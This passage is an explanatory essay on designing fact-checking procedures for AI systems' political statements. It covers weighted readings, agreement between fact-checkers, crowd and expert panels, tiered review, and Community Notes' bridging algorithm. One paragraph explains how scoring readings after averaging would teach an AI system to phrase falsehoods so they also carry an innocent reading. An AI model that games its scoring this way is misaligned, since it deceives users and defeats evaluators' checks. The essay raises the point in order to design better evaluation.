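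An evaluator who dislikes the governor could argue that everyone allows for inflation and swap the weights. The score would then be 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.69, and the claim would pass. She could also make a smaller, less noticeable change. The claim passes if the weight on the first reading is below about 0.57, so lowering it from 0.7 to 0.55 would be enough. She wouldn't have to dispute any budget figures, and a critic who examined only the evidence would find nothing wrong.

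Evaluators should therefore measure the weights where possible. They could ask a few hundred people what they take the sentence to mean, leaving out the governor's name and party, before anyone scores its accuracy. But the two parties' supporters may understand it differently. If the governor's supporters give the first reading a weight of 0.8 and her opponents give it 0.5, the claim fails with a score of 0.34 for her supporters and passes with 0.55 for her opponents. Averaging over the actual audience is a defensible compromise. Publishing the score for each reading next to the total would be better still, because a voter learns more from "wrong about dollars, largely right after inflation" than from 0.41.

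Averaging readings before applying the penalty can also reward ambiguity. Under the draft protocol that raises falsity to the fourth power, the first reading has a falsity of 0.8 and a penalty of 0.8⁴, or about 0.41. Its weight of 0.7 reduces this to about 0.29, and the second reading adds almost nothing. If evaluators average the two readings first, the falsity is 0.59 and the penalty is only about 0.12. Training an AI system with the second method would teach it to phrase falsehoods so that they also had an innocent reading. The instructions should require evaluators to penalise each reading before averaging.

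The list of readings also has to cover what a statement implies. *Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?* argues that the phrase "killer vaccine" would mislead even if COVID-19 vaccines had contributed to some deaths, because it applies a much higher standard of safety than people use elsewhere. The paper takes figures from the European Medicines Agency showing about one reported death for every 100,000 doses, but a death after vaccination is not necessarily a death from vaccination. The literally true sentence "people have died after vaccination" could create the same impression, and a checker who ignored the implied reading would pass it. But a checker who can add any implication she likes has another way to favour a side. One possible rule is to include an implied reading only if at least a tenth of surveyed listeners mention it without prompting.

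The online dispute over PolitiFact's ratings of Trump's "no guns whatsoever" and Biden's "cannot spread it to you" was essentially about how much weight to give the wording. One participant, who defended a smaller difference between the ratings, said that "cannot" may be shorthand for "cannot in any circumstances" or for "cannot, as a rule of thumb". Another replied that "cannot" is stronger than a plain denial. Someone with no plans to visit Liverpool can truthfully say "I will not go to Liverpool this year", but it would be false to say "I cannot go".

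A numerical example shows how much the defence can justify. Suppose that the strict reading of each statement scores 0.1 and the loose reading scores 0.7. If the strict reading has a weight of 0.8 for Trump and 0.5 for Biden, the weighted scores are 0.22 for Trump and 0.40 for Biden. If "False" corresponds to 0.1 and "Half True" to 0.5, PolitiFact's ratings would require a weight of 1 on the strict reading for Trump and only one third for Biden. The loose readings may also have differed in accuracy, which is a question about evidence. Asking listeners what they understood would settle the weights better than arguing about the grammar of "cannot".

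### Separating facts from values and unsettled questions

Splitting a statement also helps separate facts from values. In "the governor's reckless cuts raised class sizes", evidence can show whether class sizes rose and whether the cuts were the cause. People who disagree about how much risk is acceptable could agree on both points and still disagree about whether the cuts were reckless. PolitiFact says it does not check opinions, and a procedure could likewise mark "reckless" as not scored and check the rest.

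Many political disputes mix factual questions with value judgments. Morgan Marietta, David Barker and Todd Bowser compared how three fact-checkers handled the national debt, racism and whether climate change exists. According to Lee and colleagues' summary, the fact-checkers agreed about climate change and disagreed about the debt, and only PolitiFact had assessed the influence of racism. Whether the debt is dangerous depends partly on economic forecasts and partly on how much one minds leaving the bill to later taxpayers. A procedure could score a claim about the share of the budget spent on interest, but its users would have to establish what "dangerous" means before scoring a claim that the debt is dangerous.

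Evaluators could abuse the "not scored" label by applying it to facts that embarrass their own side. A reasonable test would be whether the speaker's supporters and critics can name an observation that would count against the claim. If they can, the claim is factual enough to score, even if nobody has made that observation yet.

Evans and colleagues propose a very permissive rule for factual questions that the evaluators can't settle, under which any sufficiently cautious statement passes. An AI system could say that the Earth seems flat to it, provided it added that most people disagree, including almost every scientist. The rule is meant to leave room for challenges to a mistaken consensus. A statement isn't cautious just because it gives a probability. A system that claims to have considered all the evidence and found God exactly 72% likely to exist could fail because it expresses great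 confidence in that figure.

A commenter on the proposal objected that people often disagree about whether a matter is controversial. A partisan may regard the other side's dissent as bad faith or hate speech, and so reject even the cautious version of its view. The commenter pointed to the pandemic, when social media platforms suppressed statements or labelled them misleading for contradicting health authorities, even though the authorities were often wrong.

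The objection is serious because the classification determines who has to add caveats. If evaluators call a question settled, the side they agree with can state its view without caveats, while the other side must mention that most experts disagree. If they call it unsettled, both sides have to be cautious. Each party would therefore want its own beliefs classified as settled.

Evans and colleagues suggest counting a question as settled if it is uncontroversial among the vast majority of people who investigate it thoroughly. This excludes people who have merely heard the party line, but people may dispute who has investigated thoroughly. *Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?* also advises caution about expert consensus, because an apparently unanimous group may have overlooked or excluded its opponents, and experts sometimes endorse a common position for practical reasons despite their doubts. Parties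 rarely argue about the facts least likely to be revised, such as that the Sun is a star.

Replacing labels such as "settled" and "unsettled" with a number might help. For example, an AI system could report what percentage of surveyed economists expect a minimum wage increase to reduce employment. Somebody still has to choose which economists to survey, but readers can see how large the majority is.

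Caveats can also mislead. If a system known to be well informed says it has no idea whether a consensus claim is true, many readers will start to doubt the consensus. If statements that a system makes "with very low confidence" turn out to be right 80% of the time, readers will learn to take the phrase to mean 80%. Under the rule as Evans and colleagues state it, expressing less confidence always makes a statement less likely to fail. A better version would also penalise a system for expressing much less confidence than its record supports.

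### How far fact-checkers agree with one another

Researchers can test how much these choices matter in practice by checking whether different fact-checkers reach the same verdict on the same claim. In 2013 the political scientists Joseph Uscinski and Ryden Butler argued that fact-checkers' methods of choosing and judging statements fall short of scientific standards. The mass communication researcher Michelle Amazeen defended fact-checking in 2015, and her research found that several fact-checkers gave consistent verdicts on political advertisements. Lim (2018), in *Checking how fact-checkers check*, reported a less favourable result, and larger studies since then have found evidence for both sides.

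| Study | What it compared | Claims in common | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazeen | Several fact-checkers on television advertisements from the 2008 and 2012 campaigns | A small sample, matched by hand | High consistency |
| Lim | PolitiFact and The Washington Post on candidates in the 2016 election | 71 in the 2017 draft | Fairly good agreement on clear truths and falsehoods, much less in between |
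| Markowitz and colleagues | PolitiFact and The Washington Post on Trump as president | About 400 | Near-complete agreement on what was false, moderate agreement on how false |
| Lee and colleagues | Snopes and PolitiFact on all subjects, 2016–2022 | 749 | 69.6% identical ratings |

Much of the difference between Amazeen's and Lim's results comes from how they treated the middle of the scale. Amazeen counted two fact-checkers as agreeing if both found something wrong, whatever the degree of inaccuracy. She told Poynter (2017), a journalism institute's website, that she did this because the outlets' scales do not correspond consistently. Lim's draft converted both scales to five points, then merged the five points into two halves. It reported that 14 of 70 statements had received completely opposite ratings, which led to headlines about fact-checkers being bad at their jobs. But Poynter found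 no claim that one outlet had rated at the true end and the other at the false end. Many of the supposedly opposite ratings were neighbours on either side of the dividing line, such as PolitiFact's "Half True" and the Post's "Three Pinocchios".

Lim also allowed for agreement by chance. The abstract of her draft, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Checking how fact-checkers check?* (2017), gives a Cohen's kappa of 0.52, which she considered much too low for social science research. Kappa is (p − c) ÷ (1 − c), where p is the share of claims on which two judges agree and c is the share on which they would agree by chance. If chance alone would produce 50% agreement, a kappa of 0.52 means that they agreed on 76%. The correction matters because fact-checkers mostly choose false claims. Two outlets that each rated 90% of claims false at random would still agree on 82%.

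Lee and colleagues reported percentages without this correction. They examined the 228 claims that Snopes and PolitiFact rated differently and concluded that only one was a real contradiction. They attributed 98 of the differences to the outlets' rating scales and 57 to claims that were not really the same. In another 13 cases, Snopes had rated a claim unproven and PolitiFact rated it false, in one case only three days later. These explanations are reasonable. However, when Crowley (2023), who works for PolitiFact, wrote an article about the study, a reader objected that if the scales differ, the "identical" ratings may not be identical either.

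The remaining 59 cases are harder to dismiss because the outlets differed in focus. One was a claim that members of Congress had given themselves a 21% pay rise. Snopes rated it "False" because salaries had not changed since 2009, while PolitiFact rated it "Mostly False" because the budgets for members' offices had gone up. The outlets agreed on the facts, but PolitiFact gave some credit to a reading of the claim that Snopes ignored.

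The one contradiction was also about interpretation. Ben Carson, a Republican politician, had written that "anyone" caught in voter fraud should be deported and lose their citizenship. Snopes and PolitiFact both checked whether he had said this about illegal immigrants. Snopes took "anyone" to mean immigrants and rated the claim "Mostly True", while PolitiFact thought it could include any American and rated the claim "Mostly False". If they had shared a list of possible readings, they could have disagreed only about how much weight to give each one. An AI model that learned to reproduce PolitiFact's ratings would also learn PolitiFact's preferred readings.

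In the comparison by Markowitz and colleagues, the severity ratings from the Washington Post and PolitiFact had a correlation of 0.45, where 1 would be a perfect match. The two outlets agreed almost perfectly on statements that PolitiFact rated "Pants on Fire", its worst rating, but the Post gave a seemingly random number of Pinocchios to statements that PolitiFact rated "Half True". For example, the Post gave Trump's claim to have won awards for environmental protection the maximum of four Pinocchios, while PolitiFact rated it "Half True" because he had once received an award for donating land.

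The near-complete agreement about what was false is weaker evidence of consistency than it seems, because the Post's database contained only statements the Post had found false or misleading. A statement it had judged true would be missing from the database, just like one it had never checked. Better evidence is that only one of the 64 statements PolitiFact rated true or mostly true appeared in the database.

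The studies also report different rates of overlap in the claims fact-checkers choose, mostly because some outlets publish more than others. The 71 shared claims in Lim's draft were 30% of the Post's 240 fact checks but 6% of PolitiFact's 1,135. When the Post tried to cover everything Trump said, its database included 77% of the relevant PolitiFact claims.

None of this shows whether the selection is politically fair. Markowitz and colleagues looked for an effect of ideology by repeating their comparison for Biden's first 100 days, and again found that the outlets often chose different claims. But they had only 11 PolitiFact statements, six of which were also on the Post's list. More importantly, two outlets with the same slant would tend to choose the same claims and give them the same ratings. Amazeen's findings are therefore good evidence against the charge that verdicts are arbitrary,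 but not against the charge that fact-checkers favour one side.

A better test would use conservative and progressive checkers and a random sample of claims from both parties. Half of the checkers on each side would work from a shared list of weighted readings, and the others would interpret the claims for themselves. If the list reduced disagreement between the two sides, especially on claims in the middle of the scale, that would show that differing interpretations had caused some of the disagreement. Any disagreement that remained among checkers using the list would have to come from how they judged the evidence.

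## Deciding who judges the claims

Once evaluators have a list of weighted readings, someone has to score each one against the evidence. The choice of judge affects how often the scores are right, what they cost, how long they take and whether both parties accept them. These aims conflict. For example, a panel of economists may know the most about the minimum wage, but it could take weeks to report, and anyone who thinks economists lean one way will discount its findings.

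Slow or expensive judges also do some harm by leaving claims unchecked. *Two Fault Lines* (2026), a paper on Community Notes, X's crowd-written corrections, describes an earlier finding that when some false headlines carry a warning, readers find the false headlines without one more believable.

### Fact-checkers and subject experts

Professional fact-checkers have the most practice, but their accuracy is hard to measure because there is no agreed set of correct verdicts to compare theirs with. Researchers usually measure how much fact-checkers agree with one another instead. For *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021) hired three experienced freelancers to research 207 news articles that Facebook's algorithms had flagged for checking. All three chose the same category (true, misleading, false or can't tell) for 49% of the articles, and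 each chose a different category for 9%. The accuracy scores they gave the articles had an average correlation of 0.69 for non-political articles and 0.56 for political ones. If a procedure relied on a single fact-checker, its verdicts would depend a good deal on who checked the claim, especially in politics.

Changing who employs the fact-checkers might make them more acceptable to Republicans. According to its *Trust Principles*, the non-profit Gigafact works mainly through local and regional newsrooms, which it counts among the most trusted information sources left. Pew's September 2026 survey gives this some support, since most people in both parties had at least some trust in local news organisations. The newsrooms publish short "Fact Briefs" that answer questions with yes or no, and they skip questions without a definite answer. This avoids the middle of the scale from true to false,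 where fact-checkers disagree most, but many political claims belong there. Gigafact reports that outside rating services such as AllSides and Ad Fontes place the briefs in the political centre. Those ratings measure slant, so they don't show whether sceptical readers trust the briefs.

Technical claims may need subject experts. *Two Fault Lines* cites research in which lay people's credibility ratings were closer to those of journalism experts than to those of scientists, so a crowd is probably a better substitute for a fact-checker than for an epidemiologist. But if experts judge a claim, somebody has to decide which field it belongs to. The claim that a higher minimum wage reduces poverty could go to labour economists or to researchers on social policy, and that choice might determine the verdict. Party representatives could agree on a list of fields before any claims come in, and evaluators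 could then draw panel members at random from people who publish in the relevant field.

### Crowds against fact-checkers

Lay people cost less than fact-checkers, and a panel with equal numbers from each party is harder to accuse of bias. Allen and colleagues recruited 1,128 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small tasks for pay. Each person rated 20 of the 207 articles after reading only the headline and the opening lines. Ratings from a politically balanced group of ten cost about $0.90 per article, and their average came close to the fact-checkers' average.

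*Moderating with the Mob* (Godel, Sanderson and colleagues, 2021) reached a much less favourable conclusion. The study gave each fresh news story to about 90 Americans and a panel of professionals. *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments* (Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues, 2021) then used articles from both studies to test new crowds against four journalists.

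| Study | Articles | What the crowd read, and when | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen and colleagues | 207 that Facebook flagged | Headline and opening, often months or years after publication | With the publisher named, crowds of 22 or more agreed with the fact-checkers' average better than the fact-checkers agreed with each other |
| Godel and colleagues | 135 popular stories from low-quality sites | Full article, within 72 hours of publication | Crowds using simple rules matched the professionals' most common verdict less than 63% of the time, against 72.8% for one professional |
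| Resnick and colleagues | About 370 from the other two collections | Full article, weeks or months after publication | Panels of 16 or more people who had searched for evidence did better than three journalists |

The choice of benchmark explains part of the conflict between the first two studies. Allen and colleagues compared the crowd with the average of three fact-checkers, but compared each fact-checker with only one other. An average is easier to match because individual quirks partly cancel out. Resnick and colleagues found a fairer comparison in the appendix to that study, in which the crowd did slightly worse than a single fact-checker. Chance may also explain some of the conflict. The less favourable study used only 135 articles, so each of its percentages has a margin of error of about eight points, and a gap of ten points is weaker evidence than it looks.

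Sanderson and Tucker (2021), who worked on the second design, compare it with the first in *A Modest Ox*. They point out that all their stories came from sites known for publishing false news, and that their raters saw the stories before most fact-checkers or other news outlets had examined them. Resnick and colleagues retested 98 articles from fringe sites in the same collection months later, and panels of 19 or more raters outperformed three journalists. This makes timing a more likely explanation for the two designs' different results and the choice of sites a less likely one, although Resnick's raters also had to pass a short quiz first. A procedure that used crowds would have to report low confidence during the first few days of a story, when people are most likely to ask a chatbot about it.

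Choosing better-informed raters helped only a little in the study of fresh news. Crowds with high political knowledge matched the professionals 64% of the time. The best machine-learning methods for combining the crowd's answers reached 68%, compared with a professional benchmark of 69.4% for the articles in that test.

Resnick and colleagues got a larger improvement by changing the task. They divided raters into three groups. The first group only read the article. The second also had to search for evidence and paste in the best link. The third reviewed links the second group had found, including the most popular links among liberals and among conservatives. Each article received 54 ratings from each group, 18 each from liberals, moderates and conservatives.

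Among raters who only read the article, eight people together could predict a journalist's rating as well as another journalist could, but all 54 together still did worse than two journalists. Among raters who did their own searches, four people matched one journalist and 16 matched three. Searching also raised the correlation between liberal and conservative ratings of the political articles from Facebook, from 0.69 to 0.81. Reviewing links that other people had found had a similar effect on party agreement, but large panels that did this were less accurate than large panels that searched, perhaps because everyone who sees the same links can make the same mistake.

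Some of the improvement may have come from the searchers being more diligent to begin with, since only 622 of 2,185 recruits qualified for the searching task, compared with 623 of 1,530 for the simple one. Political articles remained harder to judge, and even 54 raters could not match three journalists on them.

Resnick and colleagues explain their results with a simple model:

judgement = truth + group offset + individual noise

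Noise is the random part of one person's rating, and averaging reduces it. If the noise has a standard deviation of 2 points on the seven-point scale, the average of 16 independent ratings has a standard deviation of 2 ÷ √16, or 0.5. The group offset is an error that members of a group share, so adding more members doesn't reduce it. In a balanced panel, the two parties' offsets cancel only if they are equal and opposite. Suppose liberals rate an article 1.5 points too harshly and conservatives rate it 0.5 points too leniently. The panel's average will be half a point too harsh, however many members it has.

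Allen and colleagues expect partisan biases to be roughly symmetrical, but their results cannot confirm this because the fact-checkers used for comparison might be biased too. Democrats agreed with the fact-checkers more than Republicans did, even on non-political articles. In the searching group of the later experiment, it took two or three liberals to match one journalist, but five or six conservatives. Resnick and colleagues acknowledge that liberals might have judged the articles better, or the journalists might have shared the liberals' bias.

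Showing that a cheap crowd can reproduce fact-checkers' verdicts will hardly reassure a Republican who thinks fact-checkers are biased. Allen and colleagues saw this problem and chose not to pay raters for agreeing with the fact-checkers, because that would have opened the crowd to the same charge. A better test would ask crowds, fact-checkers and experts to judge disputed claims that later events will settle, such as a forecast of next year's deficit, and compare their accuracy.

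More recent evidence comes largely from Community Notes, which uses volunteers. MIT Sloan describes a study in which notes about COVID-19 vaccines agreed with expert judgement about 97.5% of the time. That is impressive, but it covers only the notes people wrote, not the false claims that never received one. *The Laziness of the Crowd* (2026) warns that raters' dislike of effort could undermine the programme. Paid panels have an advantage here because the organisers can require a search for evidence and assign claims instead of letting people pick the ones they care about.

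### Juries, and whose verdict people would accept

A cheap and fairly accurate panel is of limited use if the public rejects it. Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues ran a survey experiment on how Facebook should judge posts (*Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, 2022). According to a summary by Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, people thought algorithms were the most impartial judges but regarded expert panels as more legitimate than algorithms, paid contractors or juries of users.

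A larger experiment comes closer to testing whether both parties would trust a balanced panel. In *Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators*, Martel, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) surveyed 3,000 Americans in the summer of 2023. Each person read descriptions of 20 panels that might decide whether online posts were "harmfully misleading", and rated each panel's legitimacy on a seven-point scale. The researchers told participants to imagine that they disagreed with the panel's decision, so the ratings show how legitimate people thought a panel would be if it ruled against their views.

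When panel members did not discuss their decisions, subject experts scored 4.17, fact-checkers 4.14 and journalists 3.72. A politically balanced panel of three lay people scored 3.61, a nationally representative one 3.45, and a panel of three users of the site 3.15. A computer algorithm scored 2.97, not much better than a coin flip at 2.78.

Calling a panel politically balanced helped a little. Larger size, a test of news knowledge and discussion among the members also helped, and together they closed the gap with the experts. A representative jury of 30 with all three features scored 4.21 and a balanced jury with the same features scored 4.15, so balance added nothing once those features were in place.

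Lay juries received similar ratings from both parties, while experts did not. Republicans rated the best lay juries above the best expert panels, Democrats did the reverse, and independents rated them about equally. Yet even Republicans preferred subject experts and fact-checkers to a basic three-person lay jury. Their objection to experts seems to have less to do with expertise than with who the experts are, since a knowledge test generally raised their opinion of lay jurors. (For politically balanced juries in particular, Martel and colleagues found no evidence that the test helped among Republicans.)

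These ratings concern hypothetical panels and social media posts. A stronger experiment would use real verdicts that fact-checkers, a balanced jury and another panel had all reached. It would show Republicans and Democrats verdicts that their own side dislikes, attribute each verdict at random to one of those groups, and record whether anyone's beliefs change.

A jury could also spend several days on one question, which a quick online panel can't. Evans and colleagues suggest assembling random members of the public and giving them enough time to learn about the issue. The AI system's developers and users could present evidence in favour of its statement. In a case about the minimum wage, jurors might hear from economists with conflicting results and ask each what would change their mind. Citizen juries would be far too slow and expensive for everyday use, but Resnick and colleagues think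 they would suit appeals, reports on a platform's performance and the preparation of training data.

Whether jurors should discuss the case is less clear, although the public likes the idea. Martel and colleagues note that discussion improves a group's judgement in some settings and harms it in others, because weaker members can sway the rest. Organisers could have jurors score a claim alone, discuss it and then score it again. Publishing both sets of scores would show whether discussion had moved jurors towards the evidence or only towards the views of the most talkative juror.

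### Opposed researchers, Wikipedia's editors and prediction markets

In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree design a test together and agree in advance which results would count against each of them. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman championed the method and used it himself. In 2010 he and Angus Deaton reported that people's day-to-day happiness stopped rising above an income of about $75,000, but Matthew Killingsworth later found that it kept rising. Kahneman and Killingsworth reanalysed Killingsworth's data together, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter, and concluded in 2023 that happiness levelled off only for an unhappy minority.

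Two economists with opposite records on the minimum wage could agree on which states to compare, which workers to count and how large a fall in employment would support the claim. If the result went against one of them, people who share her politics would take her signature on the report seriously. But such a project can take a year or more, and its authority depends on each side recognising one of the economists as its own. Partisans could still disown a representative who conceded too much.

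Wikipedia's editors are much faster and charge nothing. *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025) treats these self-governing volunteers as a forerunner of today's crowd-based checking. Evans and colleagues value Wikipedia for absorbing new information quickly and drawing on many kinds of expertise. But under the verifiability rule, its editors will usually describe a dispute without resolving it. They also have to decide which sources are reliable, and a reader who distrusts most newspapers has little reason to accept that decision. The editors would probably be more useful for assembling the evidence than for scoring the claim.

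In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay, for example, $1 if an event happens. A price of 70 cents suggests that traders consider the event about 70% likely. Partisans can take part, but they lose money if they let their hopes distort their bets, so they have a reason to be accurate that survey respondents lack. Prices also adjust to news within minutes. Evans and colleagues suggest that evaluators could consult a central, subsidised market and reopen an earlier ruling when the relevant price changes.

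A prediction market still needs someone to decide which bets won. Official figures can settle "unemployment will exceed 5% in December", but not "the minimum wage increase caused the rise in unemployment". A contract on the second claim could pay out according to the later verdict of a jury or an adversarial collaboration. Traders would then be predicting that verdict, so the price would be no more trustworthy than the people who reached it.

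### Using cheap checks to predict a thorough investigation

The same idea can make expensive judges affordable. Nobody could convene a jury for every sentence a chatbot writes, so Evans and colleagues propose several tiers of evaluation. Cheap, publicly available software would check any statement that seemed mildly suspicious and predict what a full investigation would conclude. A statement would move to a more careful tier if the prediction was very uncertain, or if someone was willing to pay for the investigation. The top tier would use expert advisers or a well-informed jury and publish a thorough report. Because these investigations would be rare, evaluators could spend heavily on each one and conduct it in public.

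All the costs and error rates in this example are invented. A developer has 10,000 political statements to evaluate each month. Software checks them all and sends the 1,000 with the least certain results to lay panels whose members search for evidence. The panels send the ten hardest to a jury.

| Tier | Cost per check | Monthly cost | Statements it settles | Verdicts that differ from what the jury would decide |
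|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | $0.10 | $1,000 | 9,000 | 3%, or 270 |
| Lay panel | $20 | $20,000 | 990 | 10%, or 99 |
| Jury with expert advisers | $20,000 | $200,000 | 10 | None |

The total cost is $221,000, or about $22 per statement, compared with $200 million for sending every statement to the jury. But 369 of the final verdicts, or 3.7%, differ from what the jury would have decided. The jury also makes mistakes. If it would misjudge 5% of the statements, at most 8.7% (5% + 3.7%) of the final verdicts are wrong.

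The public would need a way to check that the software's error rate is 3% and not 30%. The jury's ordinary cases can't show this, because they include only statements that the cheaper tiers found difficult. If the software made confident errors about immigration, the jury would never see the statements involved. Evaluators should therefore send the jury a few extra statements drawn at random from the whole 10,000. Five a month would add $100,000 to the monthly cost and provide 60 test cases in a year. With the error rates in the table, about two of the 60 would reveal a wrong prediction. The true rate could then plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to nearly 12%, so a precise estimate would take several years. Evaluators could get an earlier but less authoritative estimate by sending a larger random sample to the lay panels.

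They should also report which side the errors favour. The software's 270 errors might be spread evenly between the parties, or 250 of them might be rejections of true statements by Republicans. The overall error rate would be the same, but Republicans would have good reason to reject the software in the second case.

Paid appeals could introduce another bias, because a rich campaign could afford many more $20,000 investigations than an ordinary user. Refunding the fee when an appeal succeeds would help people with strong cases, but only if they could raise the money first. A fund that paid for a fixed number of appeals from each side would help more.

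Evans and colleagues find this attractive because trust in the top tier could support trust in everything below it, using few resources. That reasoning holds if the lower tiers have a public record of accurately predicting the top tier's verdicts, but it may not persuade users. Most would only ever see verdicts from software, which Martel and colleagues found to be nearly as unpopular a judge as a coin flip. They suggest that training and evaluating algorithms on the judgements of experts or qualified lay panels might give the algorithms some of those panels' legitimacy. Researchers could test this by showing everyone the same software verdict and telling only half of them how often a jury had confirmed the software's earlier ones.

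### Forum AI's expert panels

One current project puts experts in the top tier and language models below them. Forum AI's early 2026 post *How to Train AI to Tell the Truth About Politics*, by its adviser Andy Hall, a political economist at Stanford, describes a bipartisan team with backgrounds in intelligence, journalism, academic research and foreign policy. The team aims to evaluate how AI systems handle breaking news and political subjects, independently of the government and the companies that build the systems. In one test, ChatGPT relied entirely on Al Jazeera's reporting to answer a question about why the United States and Israel had bombed Iran.

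Forum AI explains its method in *We're Teaching AI to Think Like World-Class Experts*. Staff ask the experts how they would critique an AI system's answer to a difficult question, then turn their replies into written criteria for things such as evidence, range of sources and appropriate confidence. The experts apply these criteria to real answers. When they disagree in good faith, staff revise the wording and try again. Once the experts' judgements are consistent, language models learn to reproduce their ratings and the reasoning behind them. The hardest cases go to a bipartisan panel and to Forum AI's leadership.

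The repeated testing helps address unclear instructions, which cause much of the label noise in training data. But high agreement can also come from choosing experts who already think alike, or from dropping criteria that divide them. Also, if managers have the final say on the most disputed questions, the bipartisan panel may have the least influence in the cases where both sides would especially want it.

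Forum AI wrote both posts about its own system. They give no figures for how often the experts agree with one another or how closely the language models match them, and report no outside check of either. An independent researcher could test the system on new political questions, using conservative and progressive experts who had no part in writing the criteria. If the language models matched one group much better than the other, the criteria would probably have a slant that the original experts had missed or shared.

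## Combining the judgements of people who disagree politically

When several people judge the same claim, the procedure needs a rule for combining their scores into one verdict. Averaging the scores works badly when one political side supplies most of the judges. Suppose 80 left-leaning and 20 right-leaning people rate two short corrections to a politician's post. If 95% of the left-leaning raters and 10% of the right-leaning raters approve of the first correction, and 70% of each group approve of the second, the average approval is 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 10 = 78% for the first and 70% for the second. Averaging therefore selects the first correction, even though 90% of the right-leaning raters reject it.

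A panel with equal numbers from each side makes this less likely, since the first correction would then average only 52.5%. But a third correction accepted by everyone on the left and 45% of the right would average 72.5% and beat the one that most people on both sides accept.

Bridging gives more weight to approval from people who usually disagree than to the same amount of approval from people who usually agree. In the example, it would select the second correction. Its best-known use is Community Notes on X, where volunteers write short notes on posts they consider misleading and rate one another's notes. The system began in January 2021 as Birdwatch, when X was still called Twitter.

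### How Community Notes scores a note

Raters call a note helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which count as 1, 0.5 and 0. They don't have to state their politics, because the algorithm estimates each rater's viewpoint from past ratings. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, explained the method while working at Twitter. For each rater u and note n, it predicts a rating:

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

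- μ is a baseline, the general tendency of raters to call notes helpful.
- iᵤ is the rater's leniency.
- iₙ is the note's helpfulness after allowing for the other terms. This is the note's score.
- fᵤ and fₙ are the viewpoints of the rater and the note. Their product raises the prediction when the two have the same sign and lowers it when they have opposite signs.

*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) reports that in practice the viewpoint score closely follows political ideology, with negative numbers for left-leaning raters and positive numbers for right-leaning raters.

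All these terms are unknown at first. A computer starts with guesses, compares the predicted ratings with the real ones, and repeatedly adjusts every term to make this total smaller:

sum of (rating − predicted rating)² + 0.15 × (iᵤ² + iₙ² + μ²) + 0.03 × (fᵤ² + fₙ²)

The second and third parts are penalties for large terms. The penalty on helpfulness is five times the penalty on viewpoint, so the computer attributes approval to shared viewpoint wherever it can, and a note gets a high score only for approval that viewpoint cannot explain.

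To follow the two corrections through, suppose that the baseline is 0.2, that all raters are equally lenient (iᵤ = 0), and that viewpoints are −1 on the left and +1 on the right. Leave out the penalties for now. The first correction has to satisfy two equations:

- Left: 0.2 + iₙ − fₙ = 0.95
- Right: 0.2 + iₙ + fₙ = 0.10

Solving the equations gives the first correction a viewpoint of −0.425 and a score of 0.325. For the second correction, both right-hand sides are 0.70, so its viewpoint is 0 and its score is 0.50. A correction needs a score of at least 0.40 to appear under the post, so only the second appears, and the left having four times as many raters no longer affects the result.

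The penalties matter most when only one side has rated a note. If no right-leaning rater had seen the first correction, any values with iₙ − fₙ = 0.75 would fit the ratings perfectly. Of these, a score of 0.125 and a viewpoint of −0.625 give the smallest penalty. The note would therefore score far below the threshold even though 95% of the raters on one side approved of it.

Notes that score −0.08 or less are labelled "not helpful". Notes that score above that but too low for "helpful" are labelled "need more ratings", and only contributors can see them. The 2022 version ran the calculation twice. After the first run, it dropped raters whose early ratings had matched the provisional result less than 66% of the time, and those who had written too many poor notes. These filters removed about half the raters. They keep out careless raters, but could also remove honest ones who often disagree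 with the consensus.

The basic method is still in use, with some additions. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a further requirement that the note's viewpoint lie between −0.5 and 0.5. X's team now says a note effectively needs at least ten ratings to be displayed (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, 2026). X publishes the code and the ratings, so outsiders can rerun the calculation.

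### Whether both parties trust the notes

Twitter compared bridging with its earlier rule, which selected a note if at least 84% of its ratings were helpful. In a December 2021 survey, Wojcik and colleagues showed about 7,400 users misleading tweets with or without notes. Notes selected by bridging made people 41% less likely to agree with the tweet, compared with 22% for notes selected by the earlier rule. Republicans' helpfulness ratings were about ten percentage points higher for the bridging notes, and Democrats' were about three points higher.

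This comparison probably overstates the benefit of bridging, because Twitter used the same survey to choose among several candidate algorithms, and the best scorer in such a test has usually been helped a little by chance. In a new survey of about 16,000 users the following April, the notes reduced agreement by 26%, with no significant difference between the parties. Nearly 80% of Democrats and close to half of Republicans found the notes helpful. The Republican figure is much better than fact-checkers' standing with Republicans in 2019, though the questions differ, but it is still just short of a majority.

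The surveys also suggest that measured acceptance can depend on which question people are asked. The notes had a clear effect on whether people agreed with a tweet's main claim, but no significant effect on whether they called the tweet accurate. Wojcik and colleagues suspect that some people accept the correction but still feel that the tweet expresses a larger truth.

It is unclear how much of the trust in notes comes from bridging. Drolsbach, Solovev and Pröllochs (2024), in *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media*, showed 1,810 Americans 36 posts, half of them misleading. Some participants saw the misleading posts with a flag from expert fact-checkers, some with a flag from community fact-checkers, and some with a real community note explaining what was wrong. A control group saw no fact-checks. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.59 for expert flags,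 0.57 for community flags and 0.63 for notes.

Since people trusted the community's flags slightly less than the experts', the advantage of the notes seems to come from the explanation rather than from who wrote it. The experiment did not test explanations by experts, which might have done as well or better. It also did not include notes that had failed the bridging test.

The notes were also least persuasive on misleading posts that favoured the reader's own side, where a factual-accuracy procedure would most need them. Replacing an expert flag with a note raised Trump supporters' trust by 4.2 percentage points on politically neutral posts, but by only 2.3 points on misleading posts that favoured their side. For Biden supporters, the gains were 7.4 and 6.4 points. Average trust in the notes was 0.68 among Biden supporters and 0.58 among Trump supporters, so both groups leaned towards trusting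 them, but a gap remained.

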